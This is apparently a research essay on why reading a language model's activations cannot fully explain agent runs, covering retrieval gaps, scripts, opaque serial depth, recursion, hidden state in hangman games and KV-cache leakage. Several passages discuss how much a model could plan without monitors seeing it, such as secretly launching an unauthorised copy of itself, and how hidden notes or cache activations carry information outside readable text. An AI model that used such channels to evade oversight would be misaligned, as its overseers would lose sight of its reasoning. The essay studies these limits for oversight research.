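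Some effects can reach the agent later. If the agent looks up one of those customers the next day, the wrong number enters its context, but nothing in the context shows that the agent's own script wrote it. The recipient's reaction to an email, however, may never reach the agent. Other software can also act on a change before the agent sees it, for example by texting each of the 500 new numbers.

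### Documents that a search leaves out

Most retrieval systems choose what a model reads by using a learned encoder to turn text into vectors, then returning the k documents whose vectors have the largest dot product with the query's. This kind of search always returns k documents, even if none of them contains the answer, whereas a web cache reports a miss when it doesn't have a page (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026, *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*).

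If a company has replaced its refund policy but the search returns only the old one, the model's context is the same as if the new policy did not exist. The model's activations may show how it used the old policy, but they can't show that the search missed the new one.

Better training of the encoder can't remove all such omissions. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, consider n documents whose vectors have d entries and length 1. For every possible set of k documents, they require some query that scores each document in the set at least 2γ above every document outside it. This is possible only if

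C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. The proof compares volumes. Queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them don't overlap. All these balls fit inside a single ball of radius 1 + γ, which has room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. With γ = 0.1, a million documents and k = 1,000, the vectors need at least 3,296 entries, while most web-scale systems use fewer than 1,000. Some sets of documents are then out of reach for every query, at least with that margin. The theorem doesn't identify which ones.

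Weller and colleagues also built a simple test with 50,000 short descriptions of people's tastes. Two descriptions answer each question, such as who likes a certain food. The best encoders of 2025 struggled to include even 20% of the right descriptions in their top 100 results. On a version with only 46 descriptions, the best encoder had less than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly when it received all 46 descriptions at once, so it could have used the missing ones if the search had returned them. BM25, an older method that matches words, had a near-perfect score on the full test but lost almost 90% of its performance on the small version when the researchers replaced the words with synonyms.

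A model might still notice that something is missing. Chen and colleagues told 12 models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the passages did not contain the answer. In one example, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born, and the passages name him and mention an award but do not give his birth year. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of such questions anyway. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters answered at most 3% of questions when the answer was missing, but 13.6% to 74.3% when a retrieved passage supported a wrong answer. The two studies probably differ because the passages Chen and colleagues used stay close to the question, which makes the gap harder to notice.

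Chen and colleagues also built a scorer that estimates whether the evidence is sufficient using only the question and passages, with nothing from the model that will answer. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, it ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model asked directly. But a check like this would probably accept the old refund policy, because the policy answers the question completely even though it is out of date.

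### How much the author of the code can explain

Reading activations may still help when the error is in the model's plan. The model wrote the script, so its activations while writing may show what the script was for. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter executes a wrong program exactly as written, so mistakes in turning a problem into code pass through unchecked.

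The exchange rate for pounds may be missing because the model assumed that the company uses only dollars and euros, because it thought of pounds but forgot to add them, or even because it left them out on purpose to protect someone in the London office. The script, tool results and output would be the same in each case, so the activations could contain information about the reason that no other record reliably contains. To test this, a researcher could vary what the tool description says about currencies, keep only the runs that produce identical scripts, and check whether a verbaliser can tell from the activations which description the model had read.

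Names in the code also give some evidence of how a model interprets its variables. When Gao and colleagues removed the comments from their example programs and replaced the variable names with random characters, Codex did worse on two reasoning tasks than when it reasoned in words. Such names don't affect what an interpreter computes. If the model calls a variable `total_usd`, the activations at that token may well represent an amount in dollars, even though the script will later store pounds in it. A reading of those activations would accurately report the model's belief about the currency, but that belief would be wrong.

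The reply fails when the result depends on something that happens after the model writes the script. Each of the 20 employees may be over or under the limit, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible lists. The model's activations while writing the script are the same for all of them, because the expense data arrive later. Branches in the code cause the same problem. One script in Anthropic's documentation reads a whole file if its size is below 10,000 and otherwise fetches a summary. The model wrote both branches, but the file's size determines which one runs.

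Library code adds behaviour that the model didn't write. In pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, the function that adds up a column skips missing values by default. If an earlier step turned an unreadable amount into a missing value, the total omits that expense without an error message. The model may have learned this default in training, and a probe might detect that, but whether the total omits an expense depends on the receipts.

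The model also may not have written the script in the current session. Anthropic suggests that agents save working code as functions for later use. An agent that reuses one generates only the function's name and its inputs. The forward passes that produced the function happened in an earlier session, perhaps in an older model, and perhaps nobody recorded their activations.

### Code review and execution logs

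Code review can find an error before it does any harm. A reviewer who reads the currency script can see that it treats unknown currencies as dollars, even before anyone files an expense in pounds, and can test it with invented expenses. But reviewers are often missing the same information as the model. If nobody has told them that the London office reports in pounds, the default may look harmless.

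An execution log records the actual data that the code processed, but only for the run that took place. For the expense check, a useful log would include the script, every tool call with its result, the printed output, and the versions of Python and its libraries. For a search, it would include the query, the version of the index, and the scores of some documents that ranked just below the cutoff. For a change to another system, it would include the old and new values. Anthropic advises developers to log all tool calls and results, and keeps data from its containers for up to 30 days. An investigation that starts after that depends on the developer's own records.

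With such a log, a researcher can do a counterfactual replay without a neural network. She reruns the script on the saved tool results, adds a rate of 1.30 for pounds, and sees Ben appear in the output. If the script involves no randomness, one rerun is enough to show that the missing rate caused the omission. She can then give the model the corrected output and check whether its report to the manager changes, a step where activations become relevant again. Replays are less reliable if the script uses the current time or a live service, and the researcher has to block any step that would send real messages.

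Logging conflicts with one reason for keeping data away from the model. A complete log of the Salesforce import contains every email address and phone number that the placeholders were supposed to protect. A developer could instead store a cryptographic fingerprint of each value, which would show whether the script wrote the same number that it read, but not whether that number belonged to a different customer.

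## Can a computation be spread over steps so that no single pass contains it?

When a script processes data that the model never reads, part of the work happens outside any forward pass. Even when forward passes do all the work, each may do only a small part and leave its result in a note or a file for the next one, so no recording of a single pass shows the whole computation. A transformer probably can't solve some problems any other way.

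### What a single pass can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but when each operation needs the result of the one before, the whole sequence must fit into the layers of a single pass. Writing a token lets the model spread a longer sequence over several passes, because the next pass reads the token at its first layer and can continue from there. Text that a model writes for this purpose before its answer is called a chain of thought.

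Complexity theory describes this limit by how the resources a problem needs grow with the input length n. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant as n grows and whose size grows no faster than some power of n. The gates in these circuits compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and can take any number of inputs.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of intermediate tokens t(n) changes what a transformer can decide:

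| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can decide | An example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | Probably can't work out the order of five cups after a long series of swaps |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems in L, which need working memory proportional to log n | Probably can't tell whether one-way streets connect two places on a map |
| Proportional to n | At least everything a finite-state machine can recognise | Can keep track of the cups |
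| Any power of n | Exactly the problems in P, which an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Can check the route and solve systems of linear equations |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, one of a fixed number. The five cups have 120 possible orders, so 120 states are enough to track their order.

The general result uses Turing machines, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Let CoT(t(n)) be the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. Then

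TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The left half means that a transformer with t(n) tokens can do whatever a Turing machine can do in about t(n) steps. In the proof, each new token corresponds to one step of the machine, and attention retrieves what earlier steps wrote on the tape. The right half means that the transformer can't solve any problem that needs more than about t(n) + log n cells of tape.

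These results assume that each number in the network has only about log(n + t(n)) bits. The "probably" in the table depends on widely believed conjectures that the complexity classes differ. The left half also needs a slightly unusual transformer. Each attention head divides its weight equally among the positions it selects, the mask hides the current position as well as later ones, and each sublayer can normalise a chosen part of its input. Even then, the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

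*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a stricter limit for networks that store each number in a constant number of bits. Without a chain of thought, they can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. With T intermediate tokens and vectors of length proportional to log n, they can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can. In the paper's experiments, a chain of thought greatly improved accuracy on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, especially in transformers with few layers.

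These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real model has a finite context, and the theorems don't rule out a large enough model handling 50 swaps of the cups in one pass. They also don't explain every failure. Determining whether a lock has flipped an odd number of times is a TC⁰ problem, yet in the file-lock study by Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3-8B often got it wrong without written reasoning.

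### Opaque serial depth

To say something about a particular model, one needs a number instead of a growth rate. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed one. They describe a network as a circuit of simple operations with at most two inputs each. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path, and the depth of a function f is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes it:

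Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (longest path in C)

The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Otherwise a gigantic lookup table would make every function shallow.

The next step is to mark some nodes of the computation as interpretable, usually the input and output tokens. For each interpretable node u, let fᵤ be the function that computes u from the interpretable nodes before it. The opaque serial depth is the largest of these depths:

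opaque serial depth = max over u of Depth(fᵤ)

Depth measures how long a chain of dependent operations can get before something readable appears. Adding four numbers has depth 2, because two additions can happen at once and a third combines their results. Adding n numbers has depth log₂ n, rounded up. So widening a layer adds little depth, while adding another layer increases the total by that layer's full depth.

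Finding the shallowest possible circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Upper bound for a context of T tokens | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

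Doubling the context of the largest model adds only 20 operations to the bound.

The absolute figures depend heavily on the counting rules. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values. They get at most 73 operations for each of the 22 layers of Gemma 3 1B with short-range attention, and at most 79 for each of the other four. That adds up to 1,922, less than half of the earlier bound. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a context of T tokens, their approximation is

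depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a context of 4,096 tokens, comes out at 32 × (48 + 12 + 17) = 2,464. If it writes 300 tokens, the longest chain through the whole reply could have about 740,000 operations, but the opaque serial depth is still 2,464, because a readable token interrupts the chain after every pass.

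Sheffield and colleagues find that an agent's whole run also has the depth of a single pass at maximum context, even if the agent summarises its context, stores memories as text and exchanges text messages with other agents. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on their measure of depth. They also report that OpenAI's chief scientist said the depth of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

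Passing activations forward instead of text would change the result. A model that feeds its final hidden state back into its first layer 1,000 times has 1,000 times the depth of one pass. If a model has a memory that stores activation vectors, depth can grow each time it reads and writes, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the depth as unbounded.

When opaque depth is low, the computation often passes through text, but that text may not explain the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a single node gives a snapshot of part of the state, which is far from an explanation of the algorithm. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as low-depth even if training has made it hard to understand, because they want a measure that developers can calculate before training. They also exclude computation that the model runs through tool calls, so if an agent writes a program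 that searches a billion chess positions, the search adds nothing to the measured depth.

### A universal computer made of small calls

An early experiment shows how little each call has to contain. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023), the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B simulates a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program given enough time and tape. The model's weights stay fixed. A scaffold connects it to an external memory of named entries and repeats four steps:

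1. It fetches the prompt stored under the name "op", the current instruction, and inserts the symbol at the current tape position.
2. The model reads the prompt and outputs a short string.
3. A simple parser carries out the assignments in that string. These write a symbol on the tape, move the position by one cell and store the next instruction under "op".
4. The loop continues until "op" contains the word "halt".

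The simulated machine, U₁₅,₂, has 15 states and two tape symbols. In state A, for example, it leaves the symbol it reads unchanged and moves right, then goes to state B if the symbol was 0 or stays in state A if it was 1. The prompt for state A gives one of these outcomes as the default and the other after a condition such as "if 0==1". The model only has to evaluate the condition and output the corresponding string.

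The 15 stored prompts contain the rules of the universal machine. The tape contains the program the machine is running and its data. The weights let the model follow a conditional instruction. The model never receives the whole tape, the current position or the number of steps so far.

There are 15 states and two symbols, but one state ignores the symbol, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, always choosing the most probable token to make the output deterministic, and the model got every one right. The small number of prompts limits what activations can show, because recording the model's activations on all 29 would capture every activation that any run could produce. The recordings would be the same whether the machine was sorting a list or playing chess, and only their order would differ.

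One could object that a 29-row table could replace the model, so the memory and the loop do the computing. Schuurmans restricted the parser to what a finite-state machine can do so that the universality would not come from clever software around the model. But the unlimited memory is essential, since a deterministic model that reads inputs of bounded length is on its own equivalent to a finite-state machine. The behaviour was also brittle, as some other models failed and Schuurmans couldn't get reliable results with "if, then, else" instructions.

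A language model's own output can serve as its memory in place of a separate database. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) shows that a language model can simulate a universal Turing machine without external memory if its chain of thought can grow without limit.

### Sorting eight numbers

A smaller example makes it easier to see what each pass contains. A file holds the numbers 5, 2, 8, 1, 9, 3, 7 and 4. A script shows a language model two neighbouring numbers at a time and asks it to reply "swap" if the first is larger and "keep" otherwise:

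```
for end in range(7, 0, -1):
    for i in range(end):
        if ask(a[i], a[i+1]) == "swap":
            a[i], a[i+1] = a[i+1], a[i]
```

This is bubble sort. The first sweep makes seven comparisons and moves the largest number to the end:

| Call | Numbers in the context | Reply | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 2 | Swap | 2 5 8 1 9 3 7 4 |
| 2 | 5, 8 | Keep | 2 5 8 1 9 3 7 4 |
| 3 | 8, 1 | Swap | 2 5 1 8 9 3 7 4 |
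| 4 | 8, 9 | Keep | 2 5 1 8 9 3 7 4 |
| 5 | 9, 3 | Swap | 2 5 1 8 3 9 7 4 |
| 6 | 9, 7 | Swap | 2 5 1 8 3 7 9 4 |
| 7 | 9, 4 | Swap | 2 5 1 8 3 7 4 9 |

The remaining sweeps make 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 comparisons, which brings the total to 28. The model replies "swap" 13 times, and the file is then in order.

In every call, a probe could probably detect whether the first number is larger or smaller than the second, but it could not detect from any call that the script is sorting. A second script that only has to move the largest number to the end would stop after the first sweep. Its seven contexts would be identical to the first seven of the sorting run, and so would the activations, so no probe could detect from them whether 21 more comparisons will follow.

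A single reply also carries too little information to determine the order. Eight different numbers can start in 8! = 40,320 arrangements, and distinguishing them takes log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits. Each reply gives at most one bit, so any method that relies on such replies needs at least 16 of them in the worst case.

Sorting is in TC⁰, so the work doesn't have to be divided like this. A current model that read the whole file could write the eight numbers in order. The script spreads the computation over 28 calls here, but a hard enough problem would have to be spread over several passes because of the transformer's limits. If the prompt mentioned that the comparison was part of a sort, the activations might well represent sorting as a topic, though still not the procedure.

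### When the model chooses the next pair

In this version, the script alone determines the order of the comparisons. A researcher who wants to know why the fourth and fifth numbers are compared after the third and fourth has to read four lines of Python in the script, because the activations would not help.

Now suppose the model uses a note to choose the pairs itself. The note gives the position of the current pair and the last position in the current sweep. The model writes "swap" or "keep" and a new note, and the scaffold fetches the pair that the new note specifies. After "position 3, last 7" the model should write "position 4, last 7". After "position 7, last 7" the sweep is over, so it should write "position 1, last 6".

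Each choice now comes from a forward pass, so whatever part of the context affects it must also be in the activations. A researcher can patch in activations from a note with a different position and see whether the model's new note changes to match. But she would see only part of the rule in most calls. In 21 of the 28 calls the model adds one to the position, in six it starts a new sweep, and in the last one it stops. If she sampled only calls in the middle of sweeps, she would conclude that the model compares two numbers and counts upwards.

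The notes also determine whether the purpose appears in the activations. If the note contains only two positions and the prompt gives only the rule for updating them, the model may never represent the fact that it is sorting. If the note instead begins "sorting the file in ascending order", the model reads the purpose on every later pass, and a verbaliser could plausibly report it from a single call.

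### Plans and goals

An agent's plan can likewise be entirely present in one pass, or exist only as a pattern across many. The theory of serial depth is relevant here, but mainly to how a model finds a plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result about planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. Under common conjectures, circuits of logarithmic depth can't solve this planning problem in general, so a shallow network should struggle to do much planning in one pass. Sheffield and colleagues similarly argue that many dangerous projects, such as secretly starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company, seem to require developing and revising a strategy over many steps. A model with low opaque depth would have to do much of this planning in text.

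The same limit hardly applies once the plan has been written. A single pass can read a ten-step plan in a note, because it is only a few hundred tokens long. The pass in which the agent carries out step six might then contain the plan, even though no single pass could have worked it out.

The clearest evidence of a plan inside the activations is for short plans, such as one covering a single line of verse. In the rhyming experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model had chosen its rhyme word before writing the line, and the researchers could change the choice.

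*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) studied longer runs, in which agents did research, wrote code or worked with tables. Cui and Luo skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the later layers and the predictions for later tokens. In the first turn of one coding run, skipping a middle or deep layer of a Qwen3 model made little difference to later predictions. By the fourth turn, many of the layers between 10 and 45 mattered. The pattern recurred in two separate sets of runs and when Qwen3 processed runs that another model had generated.

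This suggests that a pass late in a run does more work than an early one, but it doesn't show that the extra work is planning. The context grows every turn, so length alone might account for part of the change. Skipping layers measures where computation matters but not what it represents, so a pass that uses every layer could just be working out the next command.

There is stronger evidence that a long computation can do without any pass that contains the whole. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026), a model calls itself on subproblems in fresh contexts, and the scaffold stores the paused contexts in a stack outside the model. The main theorem is

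TIME(2^O(S(n))) ⊆ RM(O(S(n)), ∞, ∞)

Here RM is the set of problems that such recursive models can solve. Its first entry limits each context to about S(n) tokens, and the two infinity signs mean that the recursion depth and the total number of tokens are unlimited. The context must also be at least as long as the input. With contexts of this length, the model can solve problems that take a number of steps exponential in S(n), because each call needs only the input and an index identifying one step of the computation and one cell of the tape. For a computation with a trillion steps, the step number takes about 40 binary digits.

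Keeping everything in one context and summarising it periodically is weaker than recursion, because it can solve only problems whose working memory fits in the context. Yang and colleagues prove that no other way of managing a single context does better. However, recursion may need a stack with exponentially many levels, and calls may repeat work unless the system stores their answers.

They also trained a small model to play Go on a 4×4 board, using the records of an exact solver. With recursive calls, the model could evaluate longer searches through possible moves than it could in a single context, and no context had to contain the whole search. Choosing a move by looking ahead is planning in a fairly literal sense, and here the lookahead existed only across calls. However, the model had learned in training to call itself this way, so a researcher might find the recursive rule in a single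 pass, as she might find the counting rule in the sorting example, but the search it produced would be in the stack.

A goal can also be spread over steps, so that no single pass contains it. Suppose the sorting script repeats full sweeps until one needs no swaps. If someone scrambles the file halfway through, the system still sorts it. From the outside, this looks like pursuing a goal, because the system reliably reaches the same end state despite interference, but each pass still only compares two numbers.

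Similarly, suppose a company's agent chooses a supplier every week and has a note to prefer firms that have delivered before. After a year, one firm has all the contracts. The agent may have represented the aim of favouring that firm, or it may only have followed the note, which made each choice more likely to repeat the last.

Activations and a counterfactual replay would both help to distinguish these explanations. If the researcher replaces the firm's delivery record with another firm's and the contracts move to the other firm, the rule in the note is probably enough to explain the pattern. If the agent instead finds a new reason to choose the original firm, she should look for a representation of that firm as the intended winner.

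### The reply from the set of all passes

A defender of activation reading can accept all of these examples and answer that a researcher shouldn't stop at one pass. In the notation of the agent loop, the complete record of a run with N turns is

S₀, x₁, h₁, a₁, S₁, x₂, h₂, a₂, S₂, …, xₙ, hₙ, aₙ, Sₙ

with n = N in the last group. If the record also includes changes that other programs or people make to the state, it omits nothing that affected the run. Sorting is not some extra ingredient on top of the 28 comparisons and the script. What remains is to join the passes into an explanation.

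This reply is correct about what the record contains, and there is a good precedent for it within a single pass. No single layer contains the whole pass, and circuit tracing is designed to connect the layers. Connecting passes may even be easier in one respect, because the links between them are usually text, while the links between layers are vectors with thousands of entries.

In the sorting example, the k largest numbers are in the last k places, in order, after k sweeps. Programmers call such a statement a loop invariant. It is true after the first sweep, and if it is true after one sweep, correct comparisons make it true after the next, so the file must be in order after seven sweeps. Schuurmans uses the same kind of argument to prove that the simulation is exact. The memory matches the Turing machine's tape, position and state at the start, and each of the 29 cases preserves the match.

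Both proofs need a complete record of the relevant parts, known rules for how the state changes, and a short statement that connects one step with the next. Real runs often lack at least one of these. A sub-call may go to another company's model, or a website may change without leaving a log. Even with a perfect log, any explanation of what an agent did in 5,000 calls may have to be nearly as long as the log. Joining passes also requires a way to track the same piece of information from one call to another.

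The original argument was attractive because a researcher who could read the activations would need nothing else. Under the reply, she also needs the external state and the software that changes it. The statement that explains the sort is about the whole file, which no single pass contains. Both proofs require only that the model answers each small question correctly, which anyone can check from its outputs without reading activations. In the file-lock study, too, a program recovered every lock by replaying the visible history, without looking inside the model.

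Activations become useful again when the small steps go wrong or when their outputs don't reveal the reason for them. If the model outputs "keep" for 8 and 3, the proof fails at that call, and reading the activations there might show whether the model misread a number or misunderstood the instruction. Activations are also useful when a model writes its own notes, because no script contains the rule behind them.

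Examining all the passes together may still not be enough to predict what a system will do. Schuurmans proved that the system runs whatever program is on the tape, but the proof doesn't cover what a given program does. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its results have a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and researchers can still analyse many individual programs. But even someone who fully understood all 29 cases would generally have to study the program on the tape or run it to learn what it does.

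## Does anything besides text pass from one call to the next?

Separate calls are easiest to explain together when the only thing that passes between them is text a researcher can read, which is usually the case. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, the model retains nothing between requests, so the program sends the full context every time, including the standing instructions, all earlier messages and tool results, and the new message. The next call starts from that text and does not use the previous call's activations.

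Chat interfaces also usually delete a model's written reasoning before the next turn. If the model stated a decision only in that reasoning, the next call's context doesn't contain it.

### A secret word that nobody stored

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows a consequence of this with a word game. The model has to choose a secret word, show the player a row of blanks, and fill in the letters the player guesses correctly. When the researchers tried this with Gemini 3, the displayed summary of its reasoning showed that it had chosen "GALAXY". They then asked whether the word contained an A. The model said no, because in the second turn it was reasoning about "JUNGLE".

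A perfect reading of the activations in the first call would have found "GALAXY", and would have predicted the wrong answer in the second.

The researchers also prove that no agent can guarantee both consistency and secrecy as the host if its replies depend only on the public conversation. A consistent host always gives the reply that the rules require, given one fixed secret word and the public conversation up to and including the latest guess. A host that keeps the secret leaves at least one other word possible until the rules of the game settle which word it is.

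For the proof, take two words that both fit the conversation, such as "galaxy" and "jungle", and a guess that distinguishes them, such as A. The rules require different replies for the two words. But the agent's reply y has the same probabilities whichever word it chose earlier:

P(y | c, w) = P(y | c)

A single distribution can't assign probability 1 to each of two different replies, and adding randomness doesn't change that. This is another case of the screening-off relation, with the public conversation as the whole context.

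The theorem is slightly broader than its proof supports. An agent that always plays "planet" satisfies both definitions without storing anything, because its weights supply the same word every time. The proof applies only to agents that could have chosen either word before the same conversation.

Four open models with 20 to 235 billion parameters played 50 games under each condition. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others that also fitted the game so far. The model passed if it had not given the word away earlier, confirmed the revealed word and rejected the other four. A second task used the same design, but the model played a patient with a hidden illness.

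| What the next turn receives | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| The conversation and entries from existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| The conversation and all earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| The conversation and a private note, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

The existing memory systems mostly saved what the player had said, so their entries did not contain the word. The low scores in the last column come largely from Qwen3 32B, which passed no more than 20% of the illness games with any method and often revealed the illness.

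Both successful methods pass the secret to the next call as text, in a note that is usually under 100 tokens long. The player can't see the note, but a developer can log it. A model can therefore hide something from its user across calls without keeping any activations.

### Reasoning that an agent throws away

Agents can lose conclusions in the same way when a scaffold shortens the context to save tokens. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests a scaffold that deletes most of an agent's earlier reasoning but keeps all actions, tool calls and results. After each step, a second model scores every paragraph of the new reasoning by how predictable its next tokens are, and the scaffold replaces the most predictable 80% of paragraphs with a placeholder.

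With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the agent, this cut input tokens by 25.5% across 260 tasks and raised the average reward from 0.699 to 0.718. The whole gain came from security tasks, where the reward rose from 0.478 to 0.707. The reward fell on coding, office and web tasks.

Wang and colleagues examined 265 points in 31 tasks to find out which reasoning an agent still needs. At each point they recorded whether the reasoning contained a plan, constraint or conclusion that was not yet available in code, a file, a tool's output or other feedback. They measured later behavioural risk as the share of points after which the agent re-derived something, reasoned further or explicitly made a new plan. This measure counts further or repeated work, which may be harmless, rather than errors.

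The risk was 67.31% where a derived conclusion existed only in the reasoning (35 of 52 points) and 36.15% elsewhere (77 of 213). Some tasks require more replanning than others, so the researchers also compared points within the same task, which reduced the difference from about 31 to 19.75 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.00 to 37.05, so the data are compatible with an effect of almost any size up to that limit. An agent with an unwritten plan is also likely to be mid-task, when it would reason further anyway.

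Experiments that remove part of the agent's context provide better evidence. Starting from a saved state, the agent scored 0.872 with all of its earlier reasoning and the same with only the latest part. Without the latest part it scored 0.760, and without any reasoning 0.675. In another test, the agent had already written the relevant code to disk, and clearing its reasoning left the score unchanged at 0.759 but made it write two and a half times as much new reasoning afterwards. Tool results can be just as necessary. When the researchers hid an error message that the agent had already seen, it ran another command and got the same error in all nine trials. With the message visible, it went straight to editing the code in all nine.

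A linear probe predicted the risk label with an AUC of 0.844 on tasks it had not been trained on. The probe used the activations of Qwen3.5 9B, a separate model that had received the agent's context. Another model could therefore get the signal from the text, without access to the agent's activations.

Tests on the same small model also show that activations could, in principle, replace deleted text. The researchers ran the model without the earlier reasoning and copied in the activation at the last position from a run that had the reasoning. Doing this at layer 20 of 32 undid 46% of the change that deleting the reasoning had caused in the next-token probabilities, and doing it at layer 31 undid 98%. The 98% is unsurprising because an activation so close to the output nearly determines the next token.

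### What a prompt cache keeps

Companies that serve language models store activations between calls. OpenAI's prompt cache holds keys and values rather than tokens, and a later request can reuse them if its prompt begins with exactly the same content. For GPT-5.6 and later models, a cache entry lasts at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours if the developer pays more to write it.

This saves computation but adds no information. Because of the causal mask, the same beginning of a prompt always produces the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences, whether the server loads them or computes them again. The word "GALAXY" can't be recovered from the cache, because the second prompt no longer contains the reasoning in which the model chose it. If a scaffold replaces old messages with a summary, the cached entries stop matching at the first changed token, and the network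 computes the summary's keys and values from the new, shorter context.

A recording of activations made during a cache hit will lack the reused part, but a researcher can recompute it.

A cache can still leak information to a person. OpenAI notes that a user could submit guesses at someone else's prompt and learn from the cache hits whether the server had processed that text before. Developers can give each customer a separate cache key to help prevent this.

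### Summaries that contain more than their words

In an ordinary prompt cache, the visible text determines the stored activations. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, built a system in which it does not. They trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to break up their reasoning and summarise it as they go:

1. The model writes a block of reasoning, T. In the training data, a block has about 1,150 tokens on average.
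2. It writes a summary, M, of about 194 tokens, while it can still attend to T.
3. The server deletes the keys and values of T from the cache but keeps those of M.
4. The model continues with the next block, attending only to the prompt and the summaries so far.

The purpose is to save memory, and the largest size of the cache fell by a factor of two to three in most of the models. But the network computed the kept keys and values, K, while T was still visible, so they can contain information about T that the words of M leave out. If the server instead deleted the whole cache and processed the prompt p and the summary again, the new keys and values K′ would depend only on p and M. In terms of mutual information,

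I(T; K′ | p, M) = 0, but I(T; K | p, M) can be greater than 0

Kontonis and colleagues compared the two procedures on a trained Qwen3-8B. In both, the model wrote each summary with the block still in context. In the restart condition, the server then recomputed the summary's keys and values from the same words without the block. Accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was 66.1% without the restart and 50.8% with it.

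The researchers attribute the 15.3-point drop to information lost from the cache, but part of it may come from how the model was trained. The model learned to continue from summaries whose keys and values were computed with the block present, not from keys and values recomputed without it, so a model trained with restarts might lose less. The first figure also averages 64 attempts at each problem, while the second averages only eight.

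### The passcode test

A second experiment examined what the cache contains. The researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of existing reasoning traces on competition problems. They ran the model over each trace with the usual deletions and trained a small neural network to predict each digit from the keys and values of one summary. No passcode appeared in both the training and test data. The words of the summaries were unrelated to the passcode, so the network could not have learned to predict it from the visible text.

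| Summary that the probe reads | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First, written before the passcode appears | 10% (chance) | 10% (chance) |
| Second, written with the passcode in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, written after the server has deleted the passcode | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The percentages are accuracies per digit, and guessing gives 10%. The first row is a causal control. A summary that comes before the passcode can't contain information about it, so a score above chance there would have meant a fault in the experiment.

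The third summary never had access to the block with the passcode. The digits must have reached it through the keys and values of the second summary, which both the third block and the third summary could attend to. This transfer takes several layers. The probe's accuracy on the third summary rose from 10.8% at the fourth layer to 26.5% at the last layer in the smaller model, and from 12.8% to 22.4% in the larger one.

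A digit contains log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Fano's inequality relates the error rate of a guess to the remaining uncertainty. Applied to these accuracies, it gives a minimum of 1.3 bits per digit in the second summary's keys and values for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger. For the third summary, the minimum is about 0.16 and 0.10 bits, respectively.

The leak doesn't depend on training the model to use it. Kontonis and colleagues repeated the test on a tiny four-layer transformer that had to keep a running sum over blocks of digits. The probe's accuracy declined with distance but was still 1.3 times chance seven blocks after the deleted digits. During training, the probe's accuracy stayed between 17% and 19% while the model's task accuracy rose from 77% to 95%. The researchers conclude that the leak comes from the architecture.

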